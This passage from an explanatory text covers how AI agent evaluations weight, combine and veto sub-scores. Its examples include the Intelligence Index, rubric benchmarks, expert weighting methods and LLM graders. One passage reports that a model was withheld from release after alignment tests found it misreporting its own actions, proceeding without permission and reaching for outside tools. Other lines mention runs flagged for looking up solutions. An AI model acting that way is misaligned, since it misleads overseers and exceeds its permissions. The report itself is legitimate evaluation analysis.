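Each of these parts is itself a weighted sum, so the weights multiply. In satisfaction, making a valid offer, meeting the objectives and agreeing with the mediator each have a weight of one third. An invalid offer lowers an agent's trust by 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.05. Such an offer will usually differ from the mediator's recommendation too, which lowers trust by another 0.05. An agent that fails completely on all three loses only 0.15.

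Within coherence, factual accuracy has a weight of 0.8, so its share of the whole trust score is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. An agent whose figures are off by an average of 7.4% loses 0.68 × 0.074, or about 0.05, which is as much as it would lose for proposing a division of the network that can't work. The builders may not have intended to treat these two errors as equally bad, and the equivalence is only visible once the weights are multiplied.

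Asserted weights may be reasonable, since the people who build a score may know the field well. But a reader who sees only a weight of 0.15 can't tell whether 0.25 would have been equally defensible. The builder can help by stating, before seeing any results, a few of the trade-offs the weights imply.

### The Intelligence Index v5

The Intelligence Index is a prominent composite score with asserted weights. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released version 5 on 27 October, with four blocks weighted at 25% each.

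| Block | Component | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers drawn from long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% |
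| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Declining to guess when the answer is unknown | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

The four blocks have equal weights, so the nine evaluations have unequal ones. Weighting the evaluations equally would give knowledge work, which contains three of them, a third of the total and the other blocks 22% each.

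Artificial Analysis (2026) has explained part of its weighting. In version 4.2, released in September, it moved weight towards tests whose questions or answers are private, to prevent developers from gaming the index. Such tests make up 60% of version 5. Resistance to gaming is a sensible reason to trust a component more, but it is unrelated to how much a user values what the component measures.

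At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. The announcement gives both models' results on four of the nine evaluations. For each of these four, multiplying the gap between the two models by the evaluation's weight shows how much it added to Opus's lead.

| Component | Weight | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Effect on Opus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 0.15 | 46 | 42 | +0.6 |
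| HLE-Diamond | 0.10 | 68 | 64 | +0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0.15 | 59 | 63 | −0.6 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 0.10 | 61 | 72 | −1.1 |

Together, these four put Astra ahead by 0.7 points, so Opus must have gained about 1.7 points on the other half of the index.

A modest change in the weights would remove the lead. Suppose a fraction x of the total weight moves from FrontierCode to CritPt. Astra scores 30 points higher on CritPt than on FrontierCode, so its total rises by 30x. Opus scores 15 points higher, so its total rises by 15x. Astra therefore gains 15x on Opus, and closing a one-point gap takes

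x = 1/15 = 0.067

or about 7 points of weight. FrontierCode would then have 8.3% and CritPt 16.7%. A physicist might well prefer those weights to the published ones.

The figure is approximate because Artificial Analysis rounds the totals. The real gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 2 points, and closing the largest gap would take about 13 points of weight. Astra's 72 on CritPt also comes from the "high" effort setting, while its total of 57 comes from "max".

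The result also depends on where CritPt's extra weight comes from. If the four blocks have to stay equal, the evaluator could take it from Terminal-Bench-Science, which is in the same block. Astra would then gain only 7x, and closing the gap would take about 14 of Terminal-Bench-Science's 15 points. Accepting the equal blocks therefore gives more reason to believe that Opus was ahead.

New versions of the index can also reorder models. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra five points behind Claude Fable 5.1, but in version 5 Astra leads. Both the components and the weights changed between the two versions, so the reversal can't be attributed to the weights alone.

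Newer models have since overtaken both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first on version 5.0.1, which uses the same nine evaluations, with 65 points. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came second in mid-November, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That puts it at about 62, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Opus 5.5 at 59.

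GPT-6.2 Astra reached second place with a hallucination rate of 59%, meaning that when it didn't know the answer to a factual question, it usually guessed instead of saying so. With a weight of 5%, this lowers the model's total by 0.05 × 59, or just under 3 points. Halving the rate would raise the total by only 1.5 points. That is probably far too little for a shop whose agent answers customers' questions about refund policy.

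Leaving a component out of an index gives it a weight of zero, so choosing components also means choosing weights. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers eleven domains, including chip design, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain that they chose domains where they expect AI to have the most impact, and deliberately omitted government and real estate. Those two domains therefore have no weight in their ranking, which GPT-6.2 Astra leads, ahead of Fable 5.2.

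How a component scores each answer matters as well. Artificial Analysis (2026) also publishes the Decision Index, which tests models that classify documents and make similar choices. Version 2 replaced accuracy as the headline measure with a score that also rewards well-judged confidence. GLiDE v1.2 leads Drex Max v1.1 by 60 to 58 on accuracy, but Drex Max is narrowly ahead on the new score.

### Points inside a rubric

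Some of the most influential weights in an index never appear in its table because they are inside its components. For example, a rubric lists the criteria for marking one task, and the points for each criterion are weights.

*PaperBench*, which OpenAI released in 2025, asks agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Its rubrics divide each paper into a tree of progressively smaller requirements, 8,316 in all. An LLM grader passes or fails each requirement at the end of a branch, and the score at each level above is a weighted average of the scores directly below it. As in *Agoran*, the weights multiply. If a section has 40% of the paper's weight, a group has half of the section's weight, and a requirement has a quarter of the group's weight, that requirement counts for 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 5% of the final score.

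*HealthBench*, which OpenAI also released in 2025, uses rubrics written by doctors to grade answers to medical questions. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an answer's score is the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned. A similar rubric for the kettle refund might look like this.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Refunds the correct amount | 10 |
| Verifies the customer's identity | 8 |
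| Says when the money will arrive | 4 |
| Is courteous | 3 |
| Misstates the refund policy | −8 |

The highest possible score is 25 points. An agent that does everything well but never verifies the customer's identity gets 17/25, or 68%. One that verifies the customer but is curt and doesn't say when the money will arrive gets 18/25, or 72%. The two scores are almost the same, although the first agent might have sent the refund to someone impersonating the customer.

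The number of criteria also affects the weights. An author who wants to describe good tone more precisely might add five more criteria about it, worth 3 points each. The maximum then rises to 40 and the identity check falls from 32% of the task to 20%, so security counts for less, though the author may not have intended that.

FrontierCode 2.0, a component of the Intelligence Index, is a current successor to these benchmarks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it combines software tests with a rubric that an LLM grader applies. But some of its checks are "blocking", and an attempt that fails any of them scores zero, even if it earned points for tidy code. GDP.pdf goes further and gives credit only if the answer meets every criterion, so the number of points assigned to each criterion has no effect.

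Rules like these can make a whole set of weights irrelevant. In AgentStripes, Naik and colleagues place each agent on one of eight levels and weight 40 capabilities by severity. When they rated 30 public agents from their code and documentation alone, the requirements for each level, not the weights, determined the results.

### Asking experts

An evaluator can ask several people who know the work to help set the weights. In budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the sub-metrics, and the evaluator averages the answers. Here is how three people at the shop might divide the points, with the resulting lead of Agent B over Agent A from the earlier example.

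| Expert | Accuracy | Cost | Safety | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of customer service | 70 | 10 | 20 | −2.9 |
| Finance manager | 30 | 50 | 20 | 19.9 |
| Compliance officer | 35 | 5 | 60 | 1.1 |
| Average | 45 | 21.7 | 33.3 | 6.0 |

The method is quick, and the experts can see what they are giving up, because every point they give to safety has to come from another indicator. It works best with a short list, and the OECD's handbook suggests a limit of about 10 to 12 indicators, beyond which experts struggle to keep the whole budget in mind.

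The average can also hide disagreement. B leads by a wide margin on the averaged weights, but the head of customer service would choose A, and most of B's lead comes from the finance manager. Publishing the individual budgets shows readers this disagreement. The weights also depend on the choice of experts, so a panel with two finance managers would produce different ones.

The **analytic hierarchy process**, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, sets weights by having an expert compare two sub-metrics at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (overwhelmingly more important). Suppose the shop's manager considers accuracy 3 times as important as cost, safety twice as important as accuracy, and safety 5 times as important as cost. These comparisons form a matrix in which each row shows how one sub-metric compares with the others.

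| | Accuracy | Cost | Safety | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| **Cost** | 1/3 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| **Safety** | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.15 | 0.58 |

To get the weights, the evaluator multiplies the three numbers in each row, takes the cube root of each product, and divides each root by the sum of the three roots. Saaty's original method uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights for three sub-metrics.

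The three answers do not fit together perfectly. If safety is twice as important as accuracy, and accuracy 3 times as important as cost, then safety should be 6 times as important as cost, not 5. The consistency ratio measures such mismatches:

consistency ratio = (λ − n) / ((n − 1) × RI)

Here n is the number of sub-metrics and λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which equals n if the answers are perfectly consistent. RI is the average value of (λ − n)/(n − 1) for randomly filled matrices, which is 0.58 for three sub-metrics. In this case λ is 3.004 and the ratio is 0.003, well below the usual limit of 0.1. If the manager had instead called cost twice as important as safety, the answers would be circular and the ratio would be 0.63.

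This check is the method's main advantage over budget allocation, but an expert's answers can agree with one another and still be wrong. The number of questions also grows quickly, from 3 for three sub-metrics to 45 for ten.

A more serious problem with both methods is that people answer questions about importance without thinking about the scales. The manager called safety 5 times as important as cost. But Agents A and B differ by only 5 points on safety and by 45 on cost, so under the weights from the matrix, the safety difference is worth 2.9 points and the cost difference 4.9, the opposite of what the manager meant.

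A better question includes the range of each score: "Would you rather raise the safety score from 70 to 75 or the cost score from 40 to 85, and by how much do you prefer it?" Decision analysts call this method swing weighting. The question is directly about the trade-off that the weights will determine.

### Statistical weights

Some evaluators calculate the weights from the agents' results so that nobody has to judge importance. Two common methods are entropy weighting and principal component analysis.

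Entropy weighting gives more weight to sub-metrics on which the agents differ more. For each sub-metric, the evaluator divides every agent's score by the sum of all the scores to get shares p₁ to pₘ, where m is the number of agents. The entropy is

e = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₘ ln pₘ) / ln m

For each sub-metric, the value e is 1 if all agents have the same score and falls as the scores spread out. The sub-metric's weight is its 1 − e divided by the sum of 1 − e over all sub-metrics.

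Applied to the six agents in CLEAR, scaled by CLEAR's own rule, this produces the following weights.

| Dimension | Entropy weight |
|---|---|
| Cost | 49.6% |
| Latency | 48.7% |
| Reliability | 1.4% |
| Assurance | 0.2% |
| Efficacy | 0.1% |

The method gives more weight to measures on which the agents' scores vary more, regardless of how important those measures are. Task completion gets a thousandth of the weight because the six agents differ so little on it.

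Principal component analysis rescales every sub-metric to the same spread, then finds the weighted combination that varies most from agent to agent. It gives more weight to groups of sub-metrics that rise and fall together. This is useful for summarising correlated data, but the OECD's handbook warns that the resulting weights correct for overlap and do not measure importance.

In CLEAR's data, the first principal component captures about 61% of the variation. It sets cost and latency against efficacy, assurance and reliability, because cheap, fast agents tended to complete fewer tasks. Using it as a total score would mean subtracting points either for completing tasks or for being cheap and fast. Six agents are too few for a serious analysis, but a larger sample would have the same problem if better agents cost more.

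Both methods are reproducible, and an evaluator can't easily manipulate them to favour a supplier. But the weights change whenever the group of agents changes, so a supplier's score can fall because a competitor withdrew.

### Weights fitted to an outcome

If the evaluator knows how well some agents later performed in real use, it can use those results to set the weights. Suppose the shop has tried 60 agents and recorded how often staff corrected each one's work. It can then use regression to find the sub-metric weights that best predict the correction rate, and apply those weights to new agents.

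This is the only method here that tests the weights against something outside the score, but it is also the most demanding. Fitting five weights requires far more than six agents, and if two sub-metrics are closely correlated, as cost and latency are in CLEAR, the evaluator cannot tell from the data how much each one contributes to the outcome. The evaluator also has to check the predictions on agents that were not used in the fitting, because a regression always fits its own data better. The outcome also has to be worth predicting, since a shop that fits its weights to customer satisfaction might end up rewarding agents that give refunds too freely.

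Mehta's validation of CLEAR comes closest to such a test for the frameworks described so far. Mehta recruited 15 people who led AI deployments in companies and had an average of 5.9 years' experience. Each looked at results on 40 tasks and rated readiness for deployment on a 5-point scale. The experts agreed with each other fairly well (coefficient 0.78). Mehta then compared their ratings with three scores.

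| Score | Correlation with the experts' ratings |
|---|---|
| Efficacy only | 0.41 |
| Efficacy and cost | 0.58 |
| All five CLEAR dimensions | 0.83 |

Mehta concludes from this that CLEAR predicts "production success" better than accuracy does, but nobody put the agents into production. The ratings are experts' opinions about whether an agent looks ready, and Naik and colleagues correctly call them readiness ratings. These opinions are useful evidence, but the experts may overlook the same factors that the framework leaves out.

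The comparison is also less favourable to CLEAR than it seems. The six agents had almost the same efficacy, so efficacy was unlikely to correlate strongly with the experts' ratings. Efficacy alone would probably have correlated much more strongly in a group that included some very poor agents. If the experts saw the cost, latency and compliance figures while rating, part of CLEAR's correlation would exist only because they took those figures into account.

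Mehta does not state which weights produced the 0.83 correlation. If they were the defaults, the result is odd, because the experts said they valued reliability most, yet reliability has almost no effect on the six agents' totals under the default weights. If the weights were chosen to match the ratings, a high correlation is expected.

It is also unclear what each data point in the correlation represents. Mehta reports a correlation of 0.41 with a p-value of 0.03, which in a standard two-sided test means about 28 data points. The study had 6 agents, 15 experts, 40 tasks per expert and up to 600 ratings, and none of these numbers is close to 28.

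The study therefore gives some support to the view that experts who judge whether an agent is ready care about more than how many tasks it completes. It doesn't show that 0.2 is the right weight for any component. A stronger test would be to deploy the agents for several months, count complaints, reversed decisions and hours of staff time, and see which score had predicted them.

### Item-response models

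Item-response models take a different approach from the other methods, by treating the results as evidence of one underlying ability. Psychologists developed them for exams in which different people answer different questions. In a common version, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger agents from weaker ones. A computer estimates all three from the table of results.

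With a = 1, an agent of ability 1 succeeds at 73% of tasks of difficulty 0 but only 27% of tasks of difficulty 2. So an agent that scored 27% on the hard tasks and another that scored 73% on the easy ones would get the same ability estimate, even though they had no task in common. A weighted average can't compare agents this way, which gives the ability model a major advantage when developers report results on different benchmarks.

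The model still has weights, but it estimates them. When agents attempt the same tasks, each agent's ability estimate depends only on the sum of the discriminations of the tasks it solved. If all the discriminations are equal, counting successes gives the same ranking.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses this idea to combine many benchmarks into one scale. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version with better-justified uncertainty estimates, which make it easier to judge whether one model is really ahead of another.

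The main weakness is the assumption that there is only one ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. The single scale would mislead a company that wants a coding agent, even if every estimate on it is accurate.

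The distances between models are also less stable than their order. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated models' abilities from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast AI prices are falling for a given level of quality. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely affected the ranking, which agreed with the original at 0.998. But it changed the estimated rate of price decline by 0.49 log points a year, which is large next to the main estimate of 0.73. This instability can affect any score divided by a price, because the result depends on the distances between models.

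A model can also rank high on the scale without being good enough for a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Item-response models also cannot incorporate cost or safety, because a low price is not evidence of ability and an agent can become more capable without becoming more careful with customers' data. An evaluator who uses such a model to measure capability still has to decide how many capability points to subtract for each dollar spent or rule broken.

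## Combining the parts: averages, minimum standards and vetoes

In a weighted sum, a high score on one sub-metric can compensate for a low score on another. Whether an evaluator should allow this compensation depends on the sub-metrics. Cost and speed can reasonably offset each other, since a shop may be willing to pay a little more for a faster agent, but few shops would accept leaked addresses in return for more completed refunds.

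Suppose the online shop is choosing between two new agents. Agent A scores 0.95 for accuracy and 0.40 for safety, and Agent B scores 0.75 for both. Each score is a share of runs, so A completes 95% of its tasks but follows the safety rules in only 40% of its runs. Accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3.

A's total is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.785, and B's is 0.75. Compared with B, A loses 0.105 for lower safety and gains 0.14 for higher accuracy, so the shop would choose A, even though it breaks a safety rule in six runs out of ten.

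The shop could give safety more weight. If safety has a weight of w and accuracy the rest, the two totals are equal when

0.95 × (1 − w) + 0.40 × w = 0.75, so w = 0.20 / 0.55 ≈ 0.36

Above that weight, B comes first. But a larger weight only increases the penalty for a violation, and higher accuracy can still offset it. With a safety weight of 0.4, an agent with perfect accuracy and A's safety score would score 0.76 and still beat B.

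Compensation matters most for safety because the gain and the harm often fall on different people. A customer whose address the agent leaks doesn't benefit from the refunds it completes for others. The penalty for violations is also limited. A safety score can't go below zero, so an agent with the worst possible safety record loses only 0.3 of the total.

### Six rules for the same two agents

A weighted sum is only one way to combine the scores. The table applies six rules to A and B.

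| Rule | How it works | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the weighted scores | 0.785 | 0.75 | A |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the scores, with the weights as exponents | 0.733 | 0.75 | B |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 0.40 | 0.75 | B |
| Safety floor of 0.6 | Remove agents below the floor, then use the arithmetic mean | Removed | 0.75 | B |
| Lexicographic order, safety first | Compare safety, and use accuracy only to break ties | 0.40 | 0.75 | B |
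| Successful and compliant runs | Count the runs that meet both requirements | 0.35–0.40 | 0.50–0.75 | B |

Only the arithmetic mean ranks A first. The other rules differ in how much a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another, and in what they require of the data.

### The geometric mean

The formula for the weighted geometric mean is

Total = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

For A, this is 0.95^0.7 × 0.40^0.3 = 0.733. An agent with the same score on every part gets that score under both means. For any other agent, the geometric mean is lower, and the gap grows as the agent's scores become more uneven.

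The exchange rate between two sub-metrics also changes with the agent's scores. For small changes,

points of accuracy that replace one point of safety = (safety weight / safety score) / (accuracy weight / accuracy score)

For B, one point of safety is worth 0.43 points of accuracy, the same as in the weighted sum. For A, it is worth 1.02, because A's safety is much lower than its accuracy. As the safety score approaches zero, the gain in accuracy needed to offset another lost point of safety rises without limit.

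The geometric mean still allows some compensation. If A's accuracy rose to 1 and its safety stayed at 0.40, its total would be 0.76 and it would beat B. A would also win with its original scores if safety had a weight below about 0.27. An evaluator who thinks a safety score of 0.40 is unacceptable therefore can't rely on the geometric mean to exclude A.

Zeros need particular care because a single zero makes the total zero. Min-max scaling gives a zero to whichever agent comes last on each sub-metric. In Mehta's CLEAR data, ReAct-GPT-o3, ToolFormer and Reflexion each come last on at least one of the five dimensions. If all five were scaled this way, the three agents would tie at zero, although Reflexion has the highest efficacy of the six agents.

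The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) had the same difficulty with countries. It uses arithmetic means to rank 135 of them on how well they govern AI. A sensitivity analysis compared 47 ways of calculating the ranking, with different scales, weights and rules for combining the parts. Geometric averaging changed the ranking most, particularly together with equal weights. The main reason was the many zeros in the survey data, and a second was that many countries did well in some areas and badly in others.

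The geometric mean had this effect even though the analysts had softened it. They added 50 points to the scores for the index's three main parts before multiplying, and subtracted 50 from the result. Adding 0.5 in the same way to the scores of A and B gives A a total of

1.45^0.7 × 0.90^0.3 − 0.5 = 0.757

B stays at 0.75, so A is back in first place. A constant used to handle zeros can therefore decide the winner, and an evaluator who uses one should publish it alongside the weights.

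The index also publishes a range of plausible ranks for each country. Norway ranks first throughout, while China, in 42nd place, ranges from 40th to 72nd. These ranges leave out the geometric means and use only arithmetic means on linear scales, which Adeleke and colleagues consider easier to interpret and more consistent with the index's own method. That choice is reasonable if one accepts compensation, but it means the ranges don't show how much a country's rank depends on it.

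### Minimums, floors and priorities

Under the **minimum** rule, an agent's total is its lowest score, so a high score on one part cannot make up for a low score on another. The rule needs no weights, but an agent with scores of 0.95 and 0.40 gets the same total as one with 0.41 and 0.40. It also compares accuracy directly with safety, so a score of 0.6 must be equally good on both scales, which few evaluators could justify.

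A **floor** is a minimum standard for one sub-metric, and a **veto** is the rule that fails an agent for falling below it. Ali and colleagues use floors in their procedure for a bank. The weighted sum still applies above the floor, so a shop can refuse any agent that scores below 0.6 for safety and trade safety against accuracy among the rest. Unlike the minimum rule, a floor doesn't require the two scales to be comparable, but someone has to justify setting it at 0.6.

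**Lexicographic order** ranks agents by the first sub-metric and uses the second only to break ties. Measured scores rarely tie, so the second sub-metric usually has no effect. If safety comes first, an agent that scores 0.751 on safety ranks above one that scores 0.750, whatever their accuracy. An agent that refused every request might get a perfect safety score, and would then win without completing any tasks.

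One might treat small differences as ties, but this can produce a circle. Suppose that safety scores less than 0.05 apart count as equal, and three agents have these results:

| Agent | Safety | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.70 |

C ties with D on safety and beats it on accuracy, and D beats E in the same way. But E beats C on safety, because their safety scores are 0.08 apart, too far for a tie. Each agent therefore loses to another, so none is best. Fixed bands, such as 0.70 to 0.80, avoid this cycle but create new thresholds at their edges.

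A **graduated penalty** is milder than a floor. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* multiplies a country's score by 0.96 if researchers documented one case of its government using an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to rights or democratic processes. The multiplier is 0.93 for two cases, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more. The penalty affects 35 countries.

Under this penalty, a country needs stronger results elsewhere to offset such misuse, but it can still offset it fully, although Adeleke and colleagues say the penalty prevents this. A country with four cases and a score of 70 ends up with 63, the same as a country with no cases and a score of 63. If the shop applied the first step of this penalty to Agent A, A's score would fall from 0.785 to 0.754 and A would still lead B. The second step would lower A's score to 0.730, behind B.

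### Counting runs that succeed and comply

The rules so far combine averages over many runs. An evaluator can instead check each run against both requirements:

Total = runs that complete the task and break no rule / all runs

This number is easy to interpret because it is the share of tasks the agent handles acceptably. It also contains information that the separate averages lack. B succeeds in 75% of runs and complies in 75%, so its share of acceptable runs could be anywhere from 50%, if failures and violations never occur in the same run, to 75%, if they always do. For A, the range is 35% to 40%, so B leads in every case. The evaluator has to keep the results of each run to find the exact figure.

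The difference can be large. Cao and colleagues found that the share of successful runs that broke rules ranged from 27% to 78%. If an agent has a success rate of 80%, 58% of its runs would be acceptable at the lowest of these rates and 18% at the highest.

Code can similarly pass its tests without meeting the other requirements for use. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers code that agents wrote in 2024 and 2025 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automated tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the result doesn't show a fixed limit on their ability.

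Counting acceptable runs still penalises caution, as tests of task completion do, because a run in which the agent stops to ask permission scores zero, the same as a run in which it refunds a thief. The shop would want to know how many failures were of each kind, so it should publish the violation rate beside the total.

### Vetoes in tests and release decisions

Some current tests of agents include vetoes in their scoring. One is FrontierCode, which asks agents to change real open-source software. In the first version, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the maintainers of each project divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from accepting a change, and non-blockers, such as readability. A solution that failed any blocker scored zero, and any other solution received a weighted score for the criteria it met.

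Version 2.0 works the same way. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 also gave a score of zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use, such as looking up the solution.

Terminal-Bench-Science is stricter because it gives no partial credit. According to Artificial Analysis, an agent passes one of its 70 tasks only if it passes every test for that task. If a task had ten independent tests and an agent had a 95% chance of passing each, it would pass the whole task about 60% of the time. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 63%, when the Intelligence Index v5 launched, but it may have passed nearly all the tests on many of the tasks it failed.

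These vetoes apply within a single task. The benchmarks then average the results over all tasks, and the Intelligence Index adds those averages, so a model can still offset its zeros in coding with good answers in physics. Readers therefore have to check whether a veto applies to individual tasks or to the total score.

A veto can block the release of a whole model. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a system follows human intentions. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) adds that it sometimes misreported what it had done, carried on without asking permission and tried to reach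 outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). None of these accounts gives a numerical threshold, so the decision may have rested partly on judgment. OpenAI also describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that GPT-6 Astra and similar models undergo before the company uses them internally.

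### The objection to vetoes

A veto lets one measurement override all the others, so an error in that measurement matters more than it would in an average. Suppose an agent really follows the safety rules in 65% of runs and the floor is 60%. Even with a perfect grader, it has about a 12% chance of falling below the floor in a test of 100 runs. With 400 runs, the chance is less than 2%.

More runs don't help if the grader is biased. If it wrongly flags one in ten compliant runs, the agent's measured rate will settle at 0.65 × 0.9 = 58.5%, below the floor. A lenient grader could also consistently pass an unsafe agent.

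Several vetoes make the problem worse. If each run has to pass ten blocking checks, and each check independently fails 2% of faultless runs, then 18% of faultless runs will score zero.

Even when scores are measured perfectly, a minimum standard can let a small difference in one score outweigh a large difference in another. With a safety floor of 0.6, an agent that scores 0.95 for accuracy and 0.59 for safety is excluded, while one that scores 0.50 for accuracy and 0.60 for safety remains.

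One task in FrontierCode's first version was to send all of a program's warning messages through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and an older command for the rest. The program's output was the same, but the code failed a blocker. Lu and colleagues explain that the code could go wrong if someone later changed where the function sends its output. A maintainer may reasonably insist on using the function throughout, but someone using the program would see no difference between code that got full marks and code that got zero.

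The best reply is to use fewer vetoes, reserving them for violations that no other result could excuse, such as sending money to the wrong person, and to use weights for matters of degree. FrontierCode's non-blockers cover such matters of degree, although the warning-message task shows that people will disagree about which criteria should be vetoes.

Evaluators can also test a veto before using it. For each FrontierCode task, the author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution. If it fails, the criteria are too rigid. The author also tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they apply this figure to wrongly accepted solutions in one place and to all grading errors in another, so it is unclear how often good code still fails.

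Results close to the threshold should get a third verdict besides pass and fail. After 100 runs, a measured compliance rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could be below 60%. The shop can keep the agent out of service while it runs more tests and has someone read the flagged runs, because a delay usually does less harm than an unsafe release.

A weighted sum doesn't remove measurement error. If the grader had overrated A's safety by 0.12, the corrected arithmetic total would put A just behind B, but readers couldn't detect the error from the published total. A veto at least points to particular runs that a person can check. Publishing the share of runs that passed the veto alongside the final score, as FrontierCode does, also helps readers tell whether a low score came from many vetoes or from mediocre work.

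### What Arrow's theorem implies

Some evaluators avoid the problem of scales by combining ranks instead of scores. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about elections that shows the limits of this approach. Sub-metrics take the place of voters, and agents take the place of candidates. Arrow's theorem concerns four conditions that a fair rule might be expected to meet:

- It produces a complete ranking without circles, whatever the ranks on the sub-metrics.
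- If one agent ranks above another on every sub-metric, it also ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two agents depends only on their order on each sub-metric, and not on any third agent.
- No single sub-metric always determines the overall order.

With three or more agents and at least two sub-metrics, no rule based only on ranks can meet all four.

Choosing whichever agent wins on more sub-metrics fails the first condition. Suppose the order from best to worst is F, G, H on accuracy; G, H, F on safety; and H, F, G on cost. Then F beats G, G beats H and H beats F, each on two of the three sub-metrics, so the ranking is circular. Giving the sub-metrics weights of 0.7 and 0.3, as in the case of A and B, removes the circle only because accuracy then decides every comparison.

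The Borda method, an alternative in the responsible AI index's sensitivity analysis, fails the third condition. On each sub-metric, an agent gets one point for every agent ranked below it. Suppose F beats G on accuracy and cost but loses on safety, so F leads by 2 points to 1. Then two more agents enter, ranking below both F and G on accuracy and cost but between G and F on safety. G now leads by 7 points to 6, although neither F's nor G's results have changed.

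Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only ranks. Scores contain more information than ranks, so the theorem does not show that every composite score is arbitrary. If B's safety rose from 0.75 to 0.90, B would still be safer and less accurate than A, so a rule that used only ranks would give the same result as before. But B's arithmetic total would rise to 0.795, ahead of A's 0.785. With fixed scales and fixed weights, a weighted sum gives a ranking without cycles, places one agent above another if it scores higher on every sub-metric, compares two agents without reference to a third, and lets more than one sub-metric matter.

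However, the scales have to be comparable. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds for numerical scores if nobody can say how a difference on one scale compares with a difference on another. The evaluator makes that comparison by choosing the weights, and has to be able to defend them. The scales also have to stay fixed. Min-max scaling again lets a third agent affect how two others rank, as the imaginary seventh agent did in the CLEAR data.

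## Deciding what the LLM grader sees and is asked

Averages, floors and vetoes all use the grades without checking them. When the grader is an LLM, the evaluator has to decide which parts of a run to show it, whether to include the policy or a correct answer, and what form its verdict should take. These choices limit which faults the grader can find.

### What each view of a run can show

| What the evaluator examines | What it can show | What it can't show |
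|---|---|---|
| Final reply | Tone, clarity, promises to the customer | Whether the reply is true |
| All messages | Whether the agent asked for the customer's details or contradicted itself | What the agent did with its tools |
| Full trajectory | Skipped checks, steps in the wrong order, claims that a tool result contradicts | Changes that no tool result reports |
| System state | Whether the refund exists, and its amount | How the agent got there and what it told the customer |

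A grader that can't see a fault may still appear to detect it. Mohammadi (2026) showed this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated support desk, where a script handled 100 refund requests correctly. A program then produced 300 faulty runs, each by changing one step of a correct run and replaying it. All 400 labels are therefore exact without hand-labeling.

There were six types of fault, with 50 runs of each. Four types left the agent's reply unchanged: looking up the order again instead of the policy, looking up the policy for a made-up product, refunding without checking eligibility, and refunding the wrong amount. Mohammadi gave the customer's request and the final reply to Qwen2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters. For each of these four types, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs.

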